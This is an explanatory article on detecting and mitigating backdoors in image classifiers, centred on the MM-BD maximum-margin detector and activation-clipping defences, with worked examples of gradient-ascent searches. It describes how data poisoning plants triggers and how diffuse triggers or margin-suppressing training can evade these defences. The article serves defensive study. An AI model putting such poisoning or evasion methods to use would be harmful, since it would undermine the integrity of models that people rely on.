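# Detecting backdoored classes in neural networks by their maximum classification margin

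## Backdoored classifiers, logits and margins

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or stop sign. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network. A backdoored network labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it returns a class that the attacker chose in advance.

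One way to look for a backdoor in a trained network is to measure the largest margin by which it can score each class above all the others, and to suspect any class whose margin is far larger than the rest. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) proposed such a test, Maximum-Margin Backdoor Detection (*MM-BD*), which needs no training data or example images.

Training a neural network is expensive, so many people pay someone else to do it or download a network that is already trained. Either way, a stranger has had control of the weights. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed the danger by building traffic-sign detectors that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was on the sign. They then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

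An attacker can succeed with much less control than that. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who can only add a few examples to the training set, without knowing the network's design or the rest of the data. In the paper's face-recognition experiments, about 50 such examples in a set of roughly 600,000 produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

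### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as deer, truck and frog. It has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. In one of their experiments Wang, Xiang and colleagues poisoned it like this:

1. Pick a target class, say deer.
2. Make a 3 by 3 patch of random coloured noise. It covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a picture.
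3. Paste the patch onto 500 training pictures from the other nine classes, and label all 500 "deer".
4. Add them to the training set and train the network in the usual way.

The 500 added pictures show frogs, trucks and ships, but all are labelled "deer" and all contain the patch. Training reduces the network's error on the labels it receives, whether or not they are correct. Learning a single association between the patch and "deer" removes the error on all 500 pictures.

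After training, the backdoored networks classified 99.92% of test pictures from other classes as the target class when the patch was added. On clean test pictures, they averaged 91.59% accuracy, compared with 91.64% for networks trained without poison. This difference is smaller than the variation among the backdoored networks (a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points), so nobody could identify them by their accuracy.

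This holds on more than one dataset. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 backdoors that make a network misread one handwritten digit as another, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. A clean test set contains no triggers, so it never activates the backdoor. The buyer would have to test the network on images containing the trigger, and only the attacker knows what it looks like.

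### Describing an attack

The target class is the class the attacker wants the network to predict. A source class is one whose pictures the attacker wants the network to misclassify as the target. In an all-to-one attack, every class except the target is a source, as in the CIFAR-10 case above. A one-to-one attack has a single source. For example, the attacker may want trucks with the patch to be classified as deer, without needing the patch to affect how frogs are classified. In practice, the patch often affects other classes too. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, found that in one-to-one patch attacks on CIFAR-10, 54% of triggered pictures from classes the attacker had not chosen were also classified as the target. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target for some other class. Gu and colleagues,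 for example, made the network classify each triggered digit as the next one up.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class. It excludes pictures already in the target class, since those would count as successes even without a backdoor, and for a one-to-one attack it covers only the source class. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added, about 1% in the CIFAR-10 case. Published poisoning rates can use different denominators. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reports poisoned pictures as a share of the target class alone, so its 6% means 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the whole training set.

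Turner and colleagues addressed a different weakness of the standard attack, which is that its mislabelled pictures, such as a frog labelled "deer", look wrong to a person. They hid 100 mislabelled pictures among 50,000, ranked the whole set by how badly a small trusted classifier did on each picture, and found around 20 of the 100 in the top 300. Clean-label poisoning avoids mislabelling by putting the trigger only on pictures that belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged.

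A naive clean-label attack hardly works. A deer with a patch is still easy to recognise as a deer, so the network can fit the label without relying on the patch. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the success rate was above 50% for only one of the ten classes. Turner and colleagues addressed this by distorting the pictures slightly before adding the trigger, enough to make them hard for a network to classify but not enough to make the label look wrong to a person. With 75 pictures, the attack then passed 50% on half of the classes. Clean-label attacks have since become much more efficient. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 from 20 poisoned pictures, 0.04% of the set, using a faint trigger computed from a formula without any training by the attacker.

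### Types of trigger

Triggers change the picture in different ways, and this strongly affects how well some detectors work. In the formulas below, *x* is the clean picture and *m* is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger is and 0 elsewhere.

- Patch: a small pattern *u* replaces the pixels under the mask, giving (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*u*. The noise square above is one.
- Additive: a faint perturbation *v* is added to the pixel values, giving *x* + *v*, clipped to the legal range. One common version brightens every second pixel by 3/255, like a chessboard.
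- Blended: the pattern shows through the picture at low opacity α, giving (1 − α*m*)·*x* + α*m*·*u*, with α = 0.2 for example.
- Warped: a smooth distortion shifts the existing pixels slightly and adds no new content.
- Input-specific: a second network draws a different pattern for each picture, and the pattern made for one picture does not work on another.

Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced warped triggers in *WaNet* to make a trigger that people would overlook. In their test, human inspectors mistook 38.6% of the warped pictures for clean ones, compared with 8.7% for the best of the four older triggers.

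### Logits, margins and the maximum margin

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

The margin of a class, for a given input, is that class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. Suppose a network with three classes sees a picture and produces these logits:

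| Class | Logit | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 5 | 0.88 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Frog | 3 | 0.12 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Truck | −1 | 0.002 | −1 − 5 = −6 |

Only the predicted class has a positive margin. The margin can be large because the class's own logit is high or because the logits of all other classes are low. It also keeps growing after the probability is close to 1. With two classes, a margin of 10 already gives a probability of about 0.99995, and raising the margin to 50 adds less than 0.00005. This is a good reason to use logits in a test that looks for a class with abnormally strong support.

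So far the margin belongs to one picture. Now let the picture vary over everything the network may legally receive, the feasible input domain. For CIFAR-10 this means every possible setting of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) between 0 and 1, and nearly all of those settings look like static. The true maximum margin of class *c* is the largest margin that *c* reaches anywhere in that domain:

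*M*(*c*) = max over *x* of [ *g*(*c*, *x*) − max over *k* ≠ *c* of *g*(*k*, *x*) ],

where *g*(*c*, *x*) is the logit of class *c* for input *x*. Such a maximum exists, because the logits change continuously with the pixels and the domain is closed and bounded. Finding it is another matter. Nobody can try every input, so a detector runs a search and keeps the largest margin it comes across, and that figure is the estimated maximum margin.

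The estimated maximum margin can be too low but never too high, because an actual input produced it. If the search returns 30 for deer and 12 for frog, the true maximum for deer is at least 30, but the true maximum for frog could be 40, at an input the search never reached. Every detector of this kind compares estimates, so a gap between two classes is weaker evidence than it would be if the true maxima were known.

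### What the defender has to work with

MM-BD is a post-training method, meaning that it works on a network that has already been trained. The defender might be a company that downloaded the network or, in an example from Yang and colleagues, a government agency that bought it without the right to see the training data. In an older system, the data may have been lost.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender has the network's weights. The defender can therefore run the network on any input and calculate how each logit would respond to a small change in each pixel. Someone who can only send images to a remote service and read back labels cannot calculate those responses directly. The defender does not know whether there was an attack or what the trigger would look like, and has no training set to search for mislabelled images. They also have no network for the same task that they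 know to be clean. If they had one, they could use it instead, or at least learn from it what normal margins look like.

Most post-training detectors assume the defender has a small set of clean images covering every class. This is often reasonable, but not when examples are rare or costly. MM-BD uses no clean images, so it can look for evidence of an attack only in the model's weights. *CSO-LLM* (2026) starts from the same premise for large language models.

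The defender wants to know whether the network has a backdoor and, if so, which class is the target. In the basic version of the problem, there is at most one target class, and the attacker could poison the training data but did not control the training. An attacker with more control, such as the one in *BadNets*, who trains the whole network, can make detection harder.

### Reconstructing the trigger, and the gap it left

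The best-known approach before MM-BD was to reconstruct the trigger from the network. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reasoned that getting a network to classify any picture as a "deer" should normally take large changes, but that changing a few pixels is enough if deer is the backdoor's target class. For each class, their method searches for a mask and a pattern that send more than 99% of a set of clean pictures to that class, with a penalty on the size of the mask. It then flags any class whose candidate trigger is abnormally small compared with the others. On handwritten digits with a 16-pixel trigger, the search recovered a mask of size 12 in the same corner as the trigger. However, the search can only find triggers that consist of a pattern pasted through a mask. If the attacker instead warped the picture or added a small amount to a pixel's existing brightness,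 the search cannot find the real trigger, and its closest imitation may be too large to stand out.

Yang and colleagues call this mechanism mismatch. It does not always prevent detection. Nguyen and Tran found that Neural Cleanse could still detect their warped backdoors when they trained the network in the ordinary way, because the network had learned pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. The backdoor evaded detection only after they also trained the network on pictures with a random warp and the correct label.

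Still, a defender who does not know the trigger cannot know whether the guess is a good one, and a different guess only changes which triggers the detector misses. In MM-BD, Wang, Xiang and two colleagues compared Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 with PT-RED, a detector that three of the four had built earlier and that looks for small additive perturbations. PT-RED did well on additive triggers and missed most patches, while Neural Cleanse did well on patches and missed most one-pixel additive triggers that worked from every class. Neural Cleanse also has difficulty with one-to-one attacks, because it looks for a change that works on pictures from all the other classes, and a backdoor aimed at a single source class need not provide one.

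MM-BD addressed this problem by not trying to recover the trigger. The preprint appeared in 2022, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. The method needs no formula for a patch or perturbation and no clean images. For each class, it searches for the input that gives the largest margin, even if that input looks meaningless to a person. It assumes instead that a backdoor of any type will push the target class's maximum margin well above those of the other classes.

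## Why a backdoor raises one class's maximum margin

A backdoor need not produce the large margin that MM-BD detects. A network that classifies a patched frog as a deer is wrong whether the margin is 0.1 or 50. Wang and colleagues argue that the large margin is a side effect of ordinary training on poisoned pictures.

### A constant pattern among varying pictures

A backdoor trigger is nearly identical in every poisoned picture, while the ordinary features of a class vary a lot from picture to picture. A "bird" class may contain several species, photographed from different angles and distances and in different light, so any single bird feature appears in only some of the pictures.

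The trigger also needs a stronger effect than an ordinary feature. The CIFAR-10 attack uses 500 patched pictures labelled "deer". If the attacker draws them evenly from the other nine classes, about 56 are frogs, while the training set also contains 5,000 ordinary frogs labelled "frog". The network cannot learn that frog shapes indicate a deer without misclassifying those 5,000, so the patch has to outweigh everything in the picture that looks like a frog.

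Most classifiers train by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. On each example, this loss pushes the labelled class's logit up in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose that, early in training, a three-class network sees a patched frog labelled "deer":

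| Class | Probability | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Deer | 0.05 | +0.95 |
| Truck | 0.05 | −0.05 |

A patched truck would instead push the truck logit down the most. But every poisoned picture pushes the deer logit up, and the patch is the only thing they all contain, so these upward pushes add up in the weights that respond to the patch.

A backdoor increases the target class's margin in two ways, which Wang and colleagues call boosting and suppression. Boosting raises the target class's logit, and suppression lowers the logits of the other classes.

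In their account, boosting works through abnormally large activations. An activation is the number that a neuron, one unit of the network, passes to the next layer. Many image classifiers use ReLU neurons, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged, so activations have no upper limit. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, add that the lack of a limit lets the trigger's signal grow large enough to outweigh the features of the source class.

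Both papers call the process overfitting, a slightly odd term for it. Overfitting usually means that a network learns peculiarities of its training set and then does worse on new data. A backdoored network is instead too confident in a single pattern. It keeps its clean accuracy, and its backdoor works on new pictures too, a difference from ordinary overfitting that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

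The hypothesis also has to cover triggers that change from picture to picture, such as the input-specific ones. Wang and colleagues argue that these patterns differ in their pixels but share features and have similar internal representations in the network. If so, the trigger only has to be constant in the network's internal representation.

### What happens to the logits

Wang and colleagues illustrated the idea with a toy problem whose inputs have only two coordinates, so the whole input space can be plotted. It has three classes of 500 training points, each made up of many small clusters to imitate the variety of real pictures. The researchers ran two attacks on class 3, one with 10 poisoned points and one with 100, and trained a network with three hidden layers on each poisoned set. Both networks reached nearly 91% accuracy on clean points. The attack success rate was 92% with 10 poisoned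 points and 99% with 100.

They then plotted each class's margin across the plane. In both networks, the maximum margin of class 3 is far higher than those of classes 1 and 2, and the difference is more obvious with 100 poisoned points. Because the plane has only two dimensions, there is no risk of a search missing the highest point. However, the figure includes no unpoisoned network, so class 3 might have had a somewhat larger margin even without the poisoning.

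A class with more training examples can also end up with a larger margin, and adding 100 points to class 3 gives it 600 examples against 500 for the others. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by poisoning a CIFAR-10 training set while keeping every class at exactly 4,000 examples. The target class still had an unusually large margin, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which means that under the test's assumptions a margin that extreme would almost never occur in a network without a backdoor.

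The evidence for suppression comes from two CIFAR-10 networks, one clean and one with a backdoor whose target is "deer". The trigger brightens a single pixel by 75/255. For each network, Wang and colleagues searched for the input with the highest possible deer logit and recorded all ten logits at that input. The search did nothing to lower the other nine logits, yet they were much lower in the backdoored network than in the clean one. A detector that used only the target logit could therefore miss a backdoor that the margin reveals. Because this comparison covers only two networks and is shown as a plot, it demonstrates that suppression can happen but provides little evidence of how often or how strongly it does.

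Differentially private training makes overfitting harder by limiting how much any one example can change the weights and adding random noise to the changes. On five networks with a patch backdoor, it greatly reduced the margins of all classes, as one would expect if overfitting produces large margins. MM-BD still detected all five. The networks were only 58% accurate on clean pictures, but the backdoor worked 88% of the time. It seems that a trigger strong enough to override ordinary features still leaves a relatively large margin when margins in general are small.

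### The linear argument

Wang and colleagues also give a short mathematical argument for a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, *g*(*c*, *x*) = *w*(*c*) · *x*. They assume that, after training, the classifier assigns every training example, clean or poisoned, to its labeled class with a margin of at least τ.

Let *x* be a clean picture from source class *s*, *t* the target class, and *v* a trigger that the attacker adds to the pixel values.

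1. The clean picture has the label *s*, so its source logit beats its target logit by at least τ:
 *w*(*s*)·*x* − *w*(*t*)·*x* ≥ τ.
2. The poisoned copy has the label *t*, so its target logit beats its source logit by at least τ:
 *w*(*t*)·(*x* + *v*) − *w*(*s*)·(*x* + *v*) ≥ τ.
3. Multiply out line 2 to separate the picture from the trigger:
 [*w*(*t*)·*x* − *w*(*s*)·*x*] + [*w*(*t*)·*v* − *w*(*s*)·*v*] ≥ τ.
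4. Add line 1 to line 3. The terms containing *x* cancel:
 *w*(*t*)·*v* − *w*(*s*)·*v* ≥ 2τ.

The trigger has to contribute τ to cancel the source class's lead and another τ to give the target class a lead of τ.

Suppose τ = 1 and a clean frog image has a frog logit of 3 and a deer logit of 2, so frog leads by 1. In the poisoned copy, deer has to lead by 1, so the trigger must shift the difference between the logits by 2. It could do this by boosting the deer logit by 1.2 and suppressing the frog logit by 0.8, which gives 3.2 for deer and 2.2 for frog.

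The requirement is often higher. In a linear model, the trigger contributes the same amount to every picture, so it must contribute enough to flip the most difficult poisoned picture. If one of the poisoned frogs is very clear, with frog leading deer by 5, the trigger has to contribute at least 6. On the first frog, where frog led by only 1, a contribution of 6 makes deer win by 5. This example shows better than the figure of 2τ why a reliable backdoor might produce large margins.

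Wang and colleagues conclude that the target class has a guaranteed maximum margin of at least 2τ, compared with τ for legitimate examples of any class. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, for several reasons.

The bound compares only two classes, but a margin depends on all of them. If the attacker poisoned only frogs, line 4 gives no bound for trucks. If the attacker poisoned examples from every other class, the inequality holds against each of them, and the trigger on its own would have a deer margin of at least 2τ, provided it is a valid image.

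A more serious problem is that the argument gives no upper limit on the maximum margins of the clean classes. The value τ is the smallest margin in the whole training set, so it is the margin of the hardest picture. If τ is 1 and an easy truck has a margin of 12, the maximum for truck is at least 12, but the argument gives a lower bound of only 2 for deer. Since both are lower bounds, they don't show which class has the larger maximum.

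Real networks are not linear either. Wang and colleagues extend the argument to them for small additive triggers, using a first-order approximation that treats the network as linear close to a given picture. Near an ordinary picture of a frog, the deer logit must rise relative to the frog logit steeply enough in the direction of the trigger for the total gain to exceed 2τ. But this result applies only near ordinary frog pictures, and the maximum margin may lie elsewhere. The argument also does not apply to a patch, which replaces pixels and so changes each picture differently.

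We can see from the algebra why a trigger needs a strong effect on the logits, but we need experiments to find out whether the effect is strong enough to make the target class an outlier.

### Testing the cause by clipping activations

If the backdoor works through large activations, limiting them should disable it. Limiting them tests causation better than observing that backdoored networks have large margins, because it changes the supposed cause without changing the trained weights.

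Wang and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, Maximum-Margin Backdoor Mitigation (MM-BM). Unlike their detector, it needs some clean images. It gives each neuron a ceiling, so that any activation above the ceiling is cut down to it. In convolutional layers, where the same filter scans the whole image, all the neurons of one filter share a ceiling. The method chooses the ceilings as follows:

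1. Set all the ceilings so high that they have no effect.
2. Run the clean images through the network with and without the ceilings, and measure the squared difference between the logits.
3. Lower the ceilings step by step, minimising that difference plus λ times the overall size of the ceilings.
4. Raise λ while accuracy on the clean images is at least 95%, and reduce it when accuracy falls below that.

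Despite its name, MM-BM never calculates a margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, changed that with Maximum-Margin Activation Clipping (MMAC). It keeps the term that protects the clean logits, but replaces the penalty on the ceilings with a penalty on the maximum margins of the clipped network:

loss = (squared change in the clean logits) + λ × (average maximum margin over all classes).

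MMAC alternates between searching for inputs with large margins while the ceilings are fixed, and adjusting the ceilings to reduce the margins of the inputs it found. Each search uses several random starts per class. MMAC treats all classes alike, so the defender does not need to know which class is the target, or whether there is one.

On CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images per class, Wang and colleagues measured these average attack success rates:

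| Trigger | No defence | MM-BM | MMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 noise patch | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Warped | 96.3% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Input-specific | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Faint chessboard | 99.3% | 81.8% | 26.2% |

For the patch, MMAC removed almost all of the backdoor without changing the network's weights, and reduced accuracy on clean pictures only from 91.6% to 88.4%. This is good evidence that the patch backdoor depends on larger activations than the network needs to classify clean pictures.

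A low attack success rate could also mean that the clipped network gets triggered pictures wrong in some other way. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* that the original MM-BM paper did not report whether clipping restored the correct labels, or show how the ceilings changed the activations of triggered pictures. The 2023 experiments by Wang and colleagues answer the first point. Their clipped networks gave 83.6% of patched pictures the correct class with MMAC and 86.5% with MM-BM, compared with 0.6% before clipping.

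The results support the role of large activations more directly than that of large margins. MM-BM works as well as MMAC on patches, although it does not use margins. Large activations probably produce both the misclassification and the large maximum margin. Ordinary training tends to give the target class an outlying maximum margin, but the backdoor needs only a positive margin to work. Wang and colleagues trained a network whose backdoor worked 96% of the time and whose target class had no outlying maximum margin, by penalising that class's maximum margin during training and rewarding those of the other classes.

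### Concentrated and diffuse backdoors

The chessboard trigger is the exception in the table. Its average success rate after MMAC was 26%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so MMAC almost removed the backdoor from some networks and left much of it in others.

The trigger's total size does not explain this. The single-pixel trigger brightens one pixel by 75/255 in all three colours, a straight-line distance of about 0.51 in pixel space. The chessboard trigger has a similar total size, about 0.46, but spreads it over the image by changing 1,536 of the 3,072 pixel values by 3/255. Wang and colleagues found that, with 20 clean images per class and every other class as a source, MM-BM reduced the success rate of the single-pixel trigger from 91% to 9%, but that of the chessboard only from 99.9% to 99.5%.

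Wang and colleagues fitted the activation ceilings twice, once to clean pictures and once to triggered pictures labelled with the target class. The second set shows how large the activations must be for the backdoor to work. Some neurons needed much higher ceilings for the patch trigger than for clean pictures, but the chessboard trigger's ceilings were close to the clean ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network detects the faint chessboard pattern through moderate changes in many neurons.

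A backdoor could defeat clipping by spreading its effect across many neurons. Suppose a trigger raises the deer logit by 20, either through five neurons that contribute 4 each or through 200 neurons that contribute 0.1 each. If clean pictures need contributions of up to 1 from each neuron, clipping at 1 reduces the five neurons' total from 20 to 5. It hardly affects the total from the 200 neurons, because most of them never reach the limit.

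The margin depends on the total across neurons, however it is distributed among them. This would explain why MM-BD can detect a backdoor that MM-BM cannot remove. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, MM-BD detected 27 of 30 networks with a chessboard backdoor when every class was a source class, and 26 of 30 when there was a single source class. It also means that one part of the original hypothesis is too specific, because a large margin can come from a moderate shift across many neurons as well as from abnormally large activations in individual neurons.

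Penalising the margin directly should then work better on a diffuse backdoor than penalising the ceilings, and it does: the attack's success rate is 26% with MMAC and 82% with MM-BM. The remaining 26% may be due more to MMAC's limits than to a fault in the theory, since MMAC can still only put ceilings on individual neurons. An extension of MMAC gives this explanation some support. It runs each test picture through both the original and the clipped network, and treats the picture as triggered if the two predicted classes differ or if the margin falls unusually far. Wang and colleagues used this check to reduce the chessboard's success rate to 0.45%, so clipping evidently weakened the backdoor's effect even on pictures where it didn't change the predicted class.

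The division into concentrated and diffuse triggers is only a rough guide. After MMAC, the chessboard attack still succeeded 58% of the time when it had a single source class, but only 2.4% of the time when it was all-to-all, although the pattern was equally faint and spread out in both cases. How the network represents a trigger must therefore depend on what the attack trains the network to do with it. There may be no clean division inside the network either. In reviewing the evidence for another defence, which removes suspicious filters, Dunnett and colleagues observe that most filters respond at least slightly to the trigger and do not fall into separate clean and backdoor groups.

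### What the 2026 theory papers add

Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyze how a trigger affects training in models simple enough to solve mathematically. Both use two classes and study attack success, so they test the proposed mechanism but do not show how the maximum margins of ten classes would compare.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, compare a linear classifier with one that has an additional quadratic neuron, which squares how far an input lies along some direction. Training gives this neuron a weight of exactly zero unless the data is poisoned, in which case the weight becomes nonzero and the neuron acts as a dedicated trigger detector.

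Let π be the share of source-class examples that the attacker poisons and α the strength of the trigger. When π is small, the linear classifier learns a weight along the trigger proportional to πα. The trigger shifts an input by α in that direction, so it changes the output in proportion to πα². The quadratic neuron learns a weight proportional to πα² and multiplies it by the square of the distance, so its contribution is proportional to πα⁴. Doubling α therefore multiplies the linear effect by 4 and the quadratic effect by 16. In the MNIST experiment on two handwritten digits, 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1 gave a success rate of 97% with the quadratic neuron and 15% without it.

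This supports the idea that poison creates a strong response to the trigger while barely changing clean accuracy. It also suggests that the linear argument underestimates what a real network can do, because a real network can learn a new feature specifically for the trigger. However, the neuron's weight shrinks again as the trigger becomes very strong. The model also trains with squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot their target value, so it cannot reproduce the ever-growing confidence that cross-entropy allows.

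In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit in linear models, including ones trained with a form of cross-entropy. They vary the trigger's strength in training and keep it fixed at test time. As the training trigger gets stronger, the weight that the model puts on the trigger direction rises and then falls. A very faint trigger has little effect on this weight, while a very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the loss is almost zero and training does little to increase the weight further. The researchers see the same rise and fall in the attack success rate of a ResNet-18, a standard deep network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

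One of their formulas is an averaged version of the 2τ argument. It is α*h* = *M*₁ + *M*₂, where α is the trigger's strength, *h* is the weight along the trigger, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average margins of the clean and poisoned examples. If both averages are 1, the trigger contributes 2, as before. A stronger trigger can make the same contribution with less weight. For example, the weight must be 4 at strength 0.5, but only 0.5 at strength 4.

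This matters for a detector that searches the whole input domain, because it can move much further along the trigger direction than the attacker did. In this example, moving 4 units raises the output by 16 for the faint trigger and by only 2 for the strong one. Real networks are not linear, and training may not reach the same average margins for both triggers, but there is no reason to assume that a more visible trigger will leave a larger maximum margin.

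Flynn and colleagues also prove, for squared error, that the most effective trigger lies in the direction where the clean data vary least. This fits the original hypothesis well, since such a direction carries little information about the ordinary classes and a constant pattern there has little to compete with. Seddik and Seddik's formula agrees, because it makes the required trigger strength proportional to the standard deviation of the data in the trigger's direction, so a weaker trigger is enough where the data vary less. Their text, however, states the opposite, that weaker triggers are enough along directions of high variance. The chessboard is probably a good example of a low-variance trigger, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values and an alternating pattern is rare. That would help to explain how a change of 3/255 can control the prediction, although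 the attack needed 2,000 poisoned pictures where the patch needed 500.

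## Estimating the maximum margin by gradient ascent

To find out whether one class has an unusually large maximum margin, the defender first needs a figure for every class. For class *c*, the problem is to

maximise *g*(*c*, *x*) − max over *k* ≠ *c* of *g*(*k*, *x*), over every *x* in the feasible input domain.

*Universal Post-Training Backdoor Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the MM-BD paper, uses projected gradient ascent to search for the maximum margin. The method changes the picture in small steps that raise the margin, and moves it back into the legal range after each step.

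### The search step by step

The search uses the same calculation as training, but it changes the picture and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step, the computer works backwards through the network to find the gradient of the margin, a list with one number for each pixel value (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Each number is the rate at which the margin would rise if that pixel value rose slightly.

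1. Choose a class *c*.
2. Make a random picture by drawing every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1. The result looks like coloured static.
3. Run the picture through the network and find the strongest rival *k*, the class with the largest logit apart from *c*.
4. With the weights frozen, calculate the gradient of *g*(*c*, *x*) − *g*(*k*, *x*).
5. Multiply the gradient by a step size η and add it to the picture.
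6. Clip the picture, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the margin changes by less than a 10⁻⁵ fraction of its value from one step to the next. At a margin of 30, that is a change of less than 0.0003.
8. Start again from a new random picture, until there have been 30 starts, and keep the largest margin.
9. Do the same for every other class.

Steps 4 to 6 amount to one formula:

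*x* ← clip( *x* + η [ ∇*g*(*c*, *x*) − ∇*g*(*k*, *x*) ] ),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. Clipping may look crude, but it gives the legal picture closest to the one that step 5 produced, because each pixel value has its own limits and can be corrected separately.

The search needs several starts because the margin of a real network can have many peaks, and gradient ascent climbs only the one it starts on. MM-BD keeps the highest peak it finds for each class. Its 30 starts may miss the highest one that exists, but Wang and colleagues say that neither the number of starts nor the stopping threshold is critical to detection accuracy. Because the starts are random, two runs on the same network can give different estimates, so Yang and colleagues ran every detector five times on each network.

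### An example with two pixels

Suppose that a picture has only two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and that a network with three classes has these logits:

*g*₁ = 4*x*₁, *g*₂ = 2*x*₂ + 1, *g*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂.

The search for class 1 starts at (0.4, 0.6) with a step size of 0.1. The logits there are 1.6, 2.2 and 1.0. Class 2 has the largest logit, so the network would classify this picture as class 2, and the margin for class 1 is 1.6 − 2.2 = −0.6.

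The difference *g*₁ − *g*₂ is 4*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 1. It rises by 4 for each unit increase in *x*₁ and falls by 2 for each unit increase in *x*₂, so the gradient is (4, −2). Multiplying the gradient by 0.1 gives a step of (0.4, −0.2).

| Step | Before clipping | After clipping | *g*₁ | *g*₂ | *g*₃ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
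| 2 | (1.2, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.2) | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | (1.4, 0.0) | (1.0, 0.0) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The second step would make the first pixel brighter than the legal maximum, so clipping moves the point back to the edge of the square. Darkening the second pixel can still improve the margin, and the third step reaches the corner at (1, 0). Another step leads to (1.4, −0.2), which clipping returns to the same corner. The margin no longer changes, so the search stops.

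Here, 3.0 is also the true maximum, because *g*₁ is never more than 4 and *g*₂ is never less than 1. Because the logits are linear, the margin has no separate lower peaks where the search could get stuck, but the margin of a deep network may have them.

### When the strongest rival changes

The gradient at each step includes only one competing class, the one with the highest logit. As the search lowers that logit, another class's logit can become the highest, and from the next step the search lowers that one instead.

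The search for class 2 in the same network shows this. At (0.4, 0.6), the strongest rival is class 1, and the gradient of *g*₂ − *g*₁ is (−4, 2). The first step leads to (0, 0.8), where the logits are 0, 2.6 and 0.8. Class 3 is now the strongest rival, so the search follows the gradient of *g*₂ − *g*₃, which is (−1, 1). Two more steps take the picture to (0, 1), with a margin of 2.

A change of rival can also cause trouble. When two rivals have nearly equal logits, a step that lowers one may raise the other by more, and the margin falls. The search for class 3 can get caught in a loop of this kind:

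| Picture | Strongest rival | Margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | Class 1 | −0.9 | (−0.3, +0.1) |
| (0, 0.1) | Class 2 | −1.1 | (+0.1, −0.1) |
| (0.1, 0) | Class 2 | −0.9 | (+0.1, −0.1) |
| (0.2, 0) | Class 2 | −0.8 | (+0.1, −0.1) |

After the fourth row, clipping returns the picture to (0.3, 0) and the cycle repeats. The maximum margin is −0.75, at (0.25, 0), where classes 1 and 2 tie, but steps of this size keep overshooting that point. Smaller steps would get closer. An implementation can also limit the number of steps and keep the highest margin found.

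Wang and colleagues write that convergence is guaranteed when the logits are continuous and the domain is closed and bounded. These conditions guarantee that a maximum exists but, as the loop shows, gradient ascent with a fixed step size may not converge to it.

The maximum margin for class 3 is negative because this network does not predict class 3 for any input. A useful classifier predicts each class for at least some pictures, and those pictures have a positive margin for that class, so the classifier's true maximum margins are all positive.

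### Why the search maximises the margin

A simpler detector could maximise the class's own logit and ignore the others. One objection is that logits have no fixed zero point. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But maximum logits of 30 for deer and 10 for frog would become 130 and 110, making deer look much less unusual, while the margins would stay the same.

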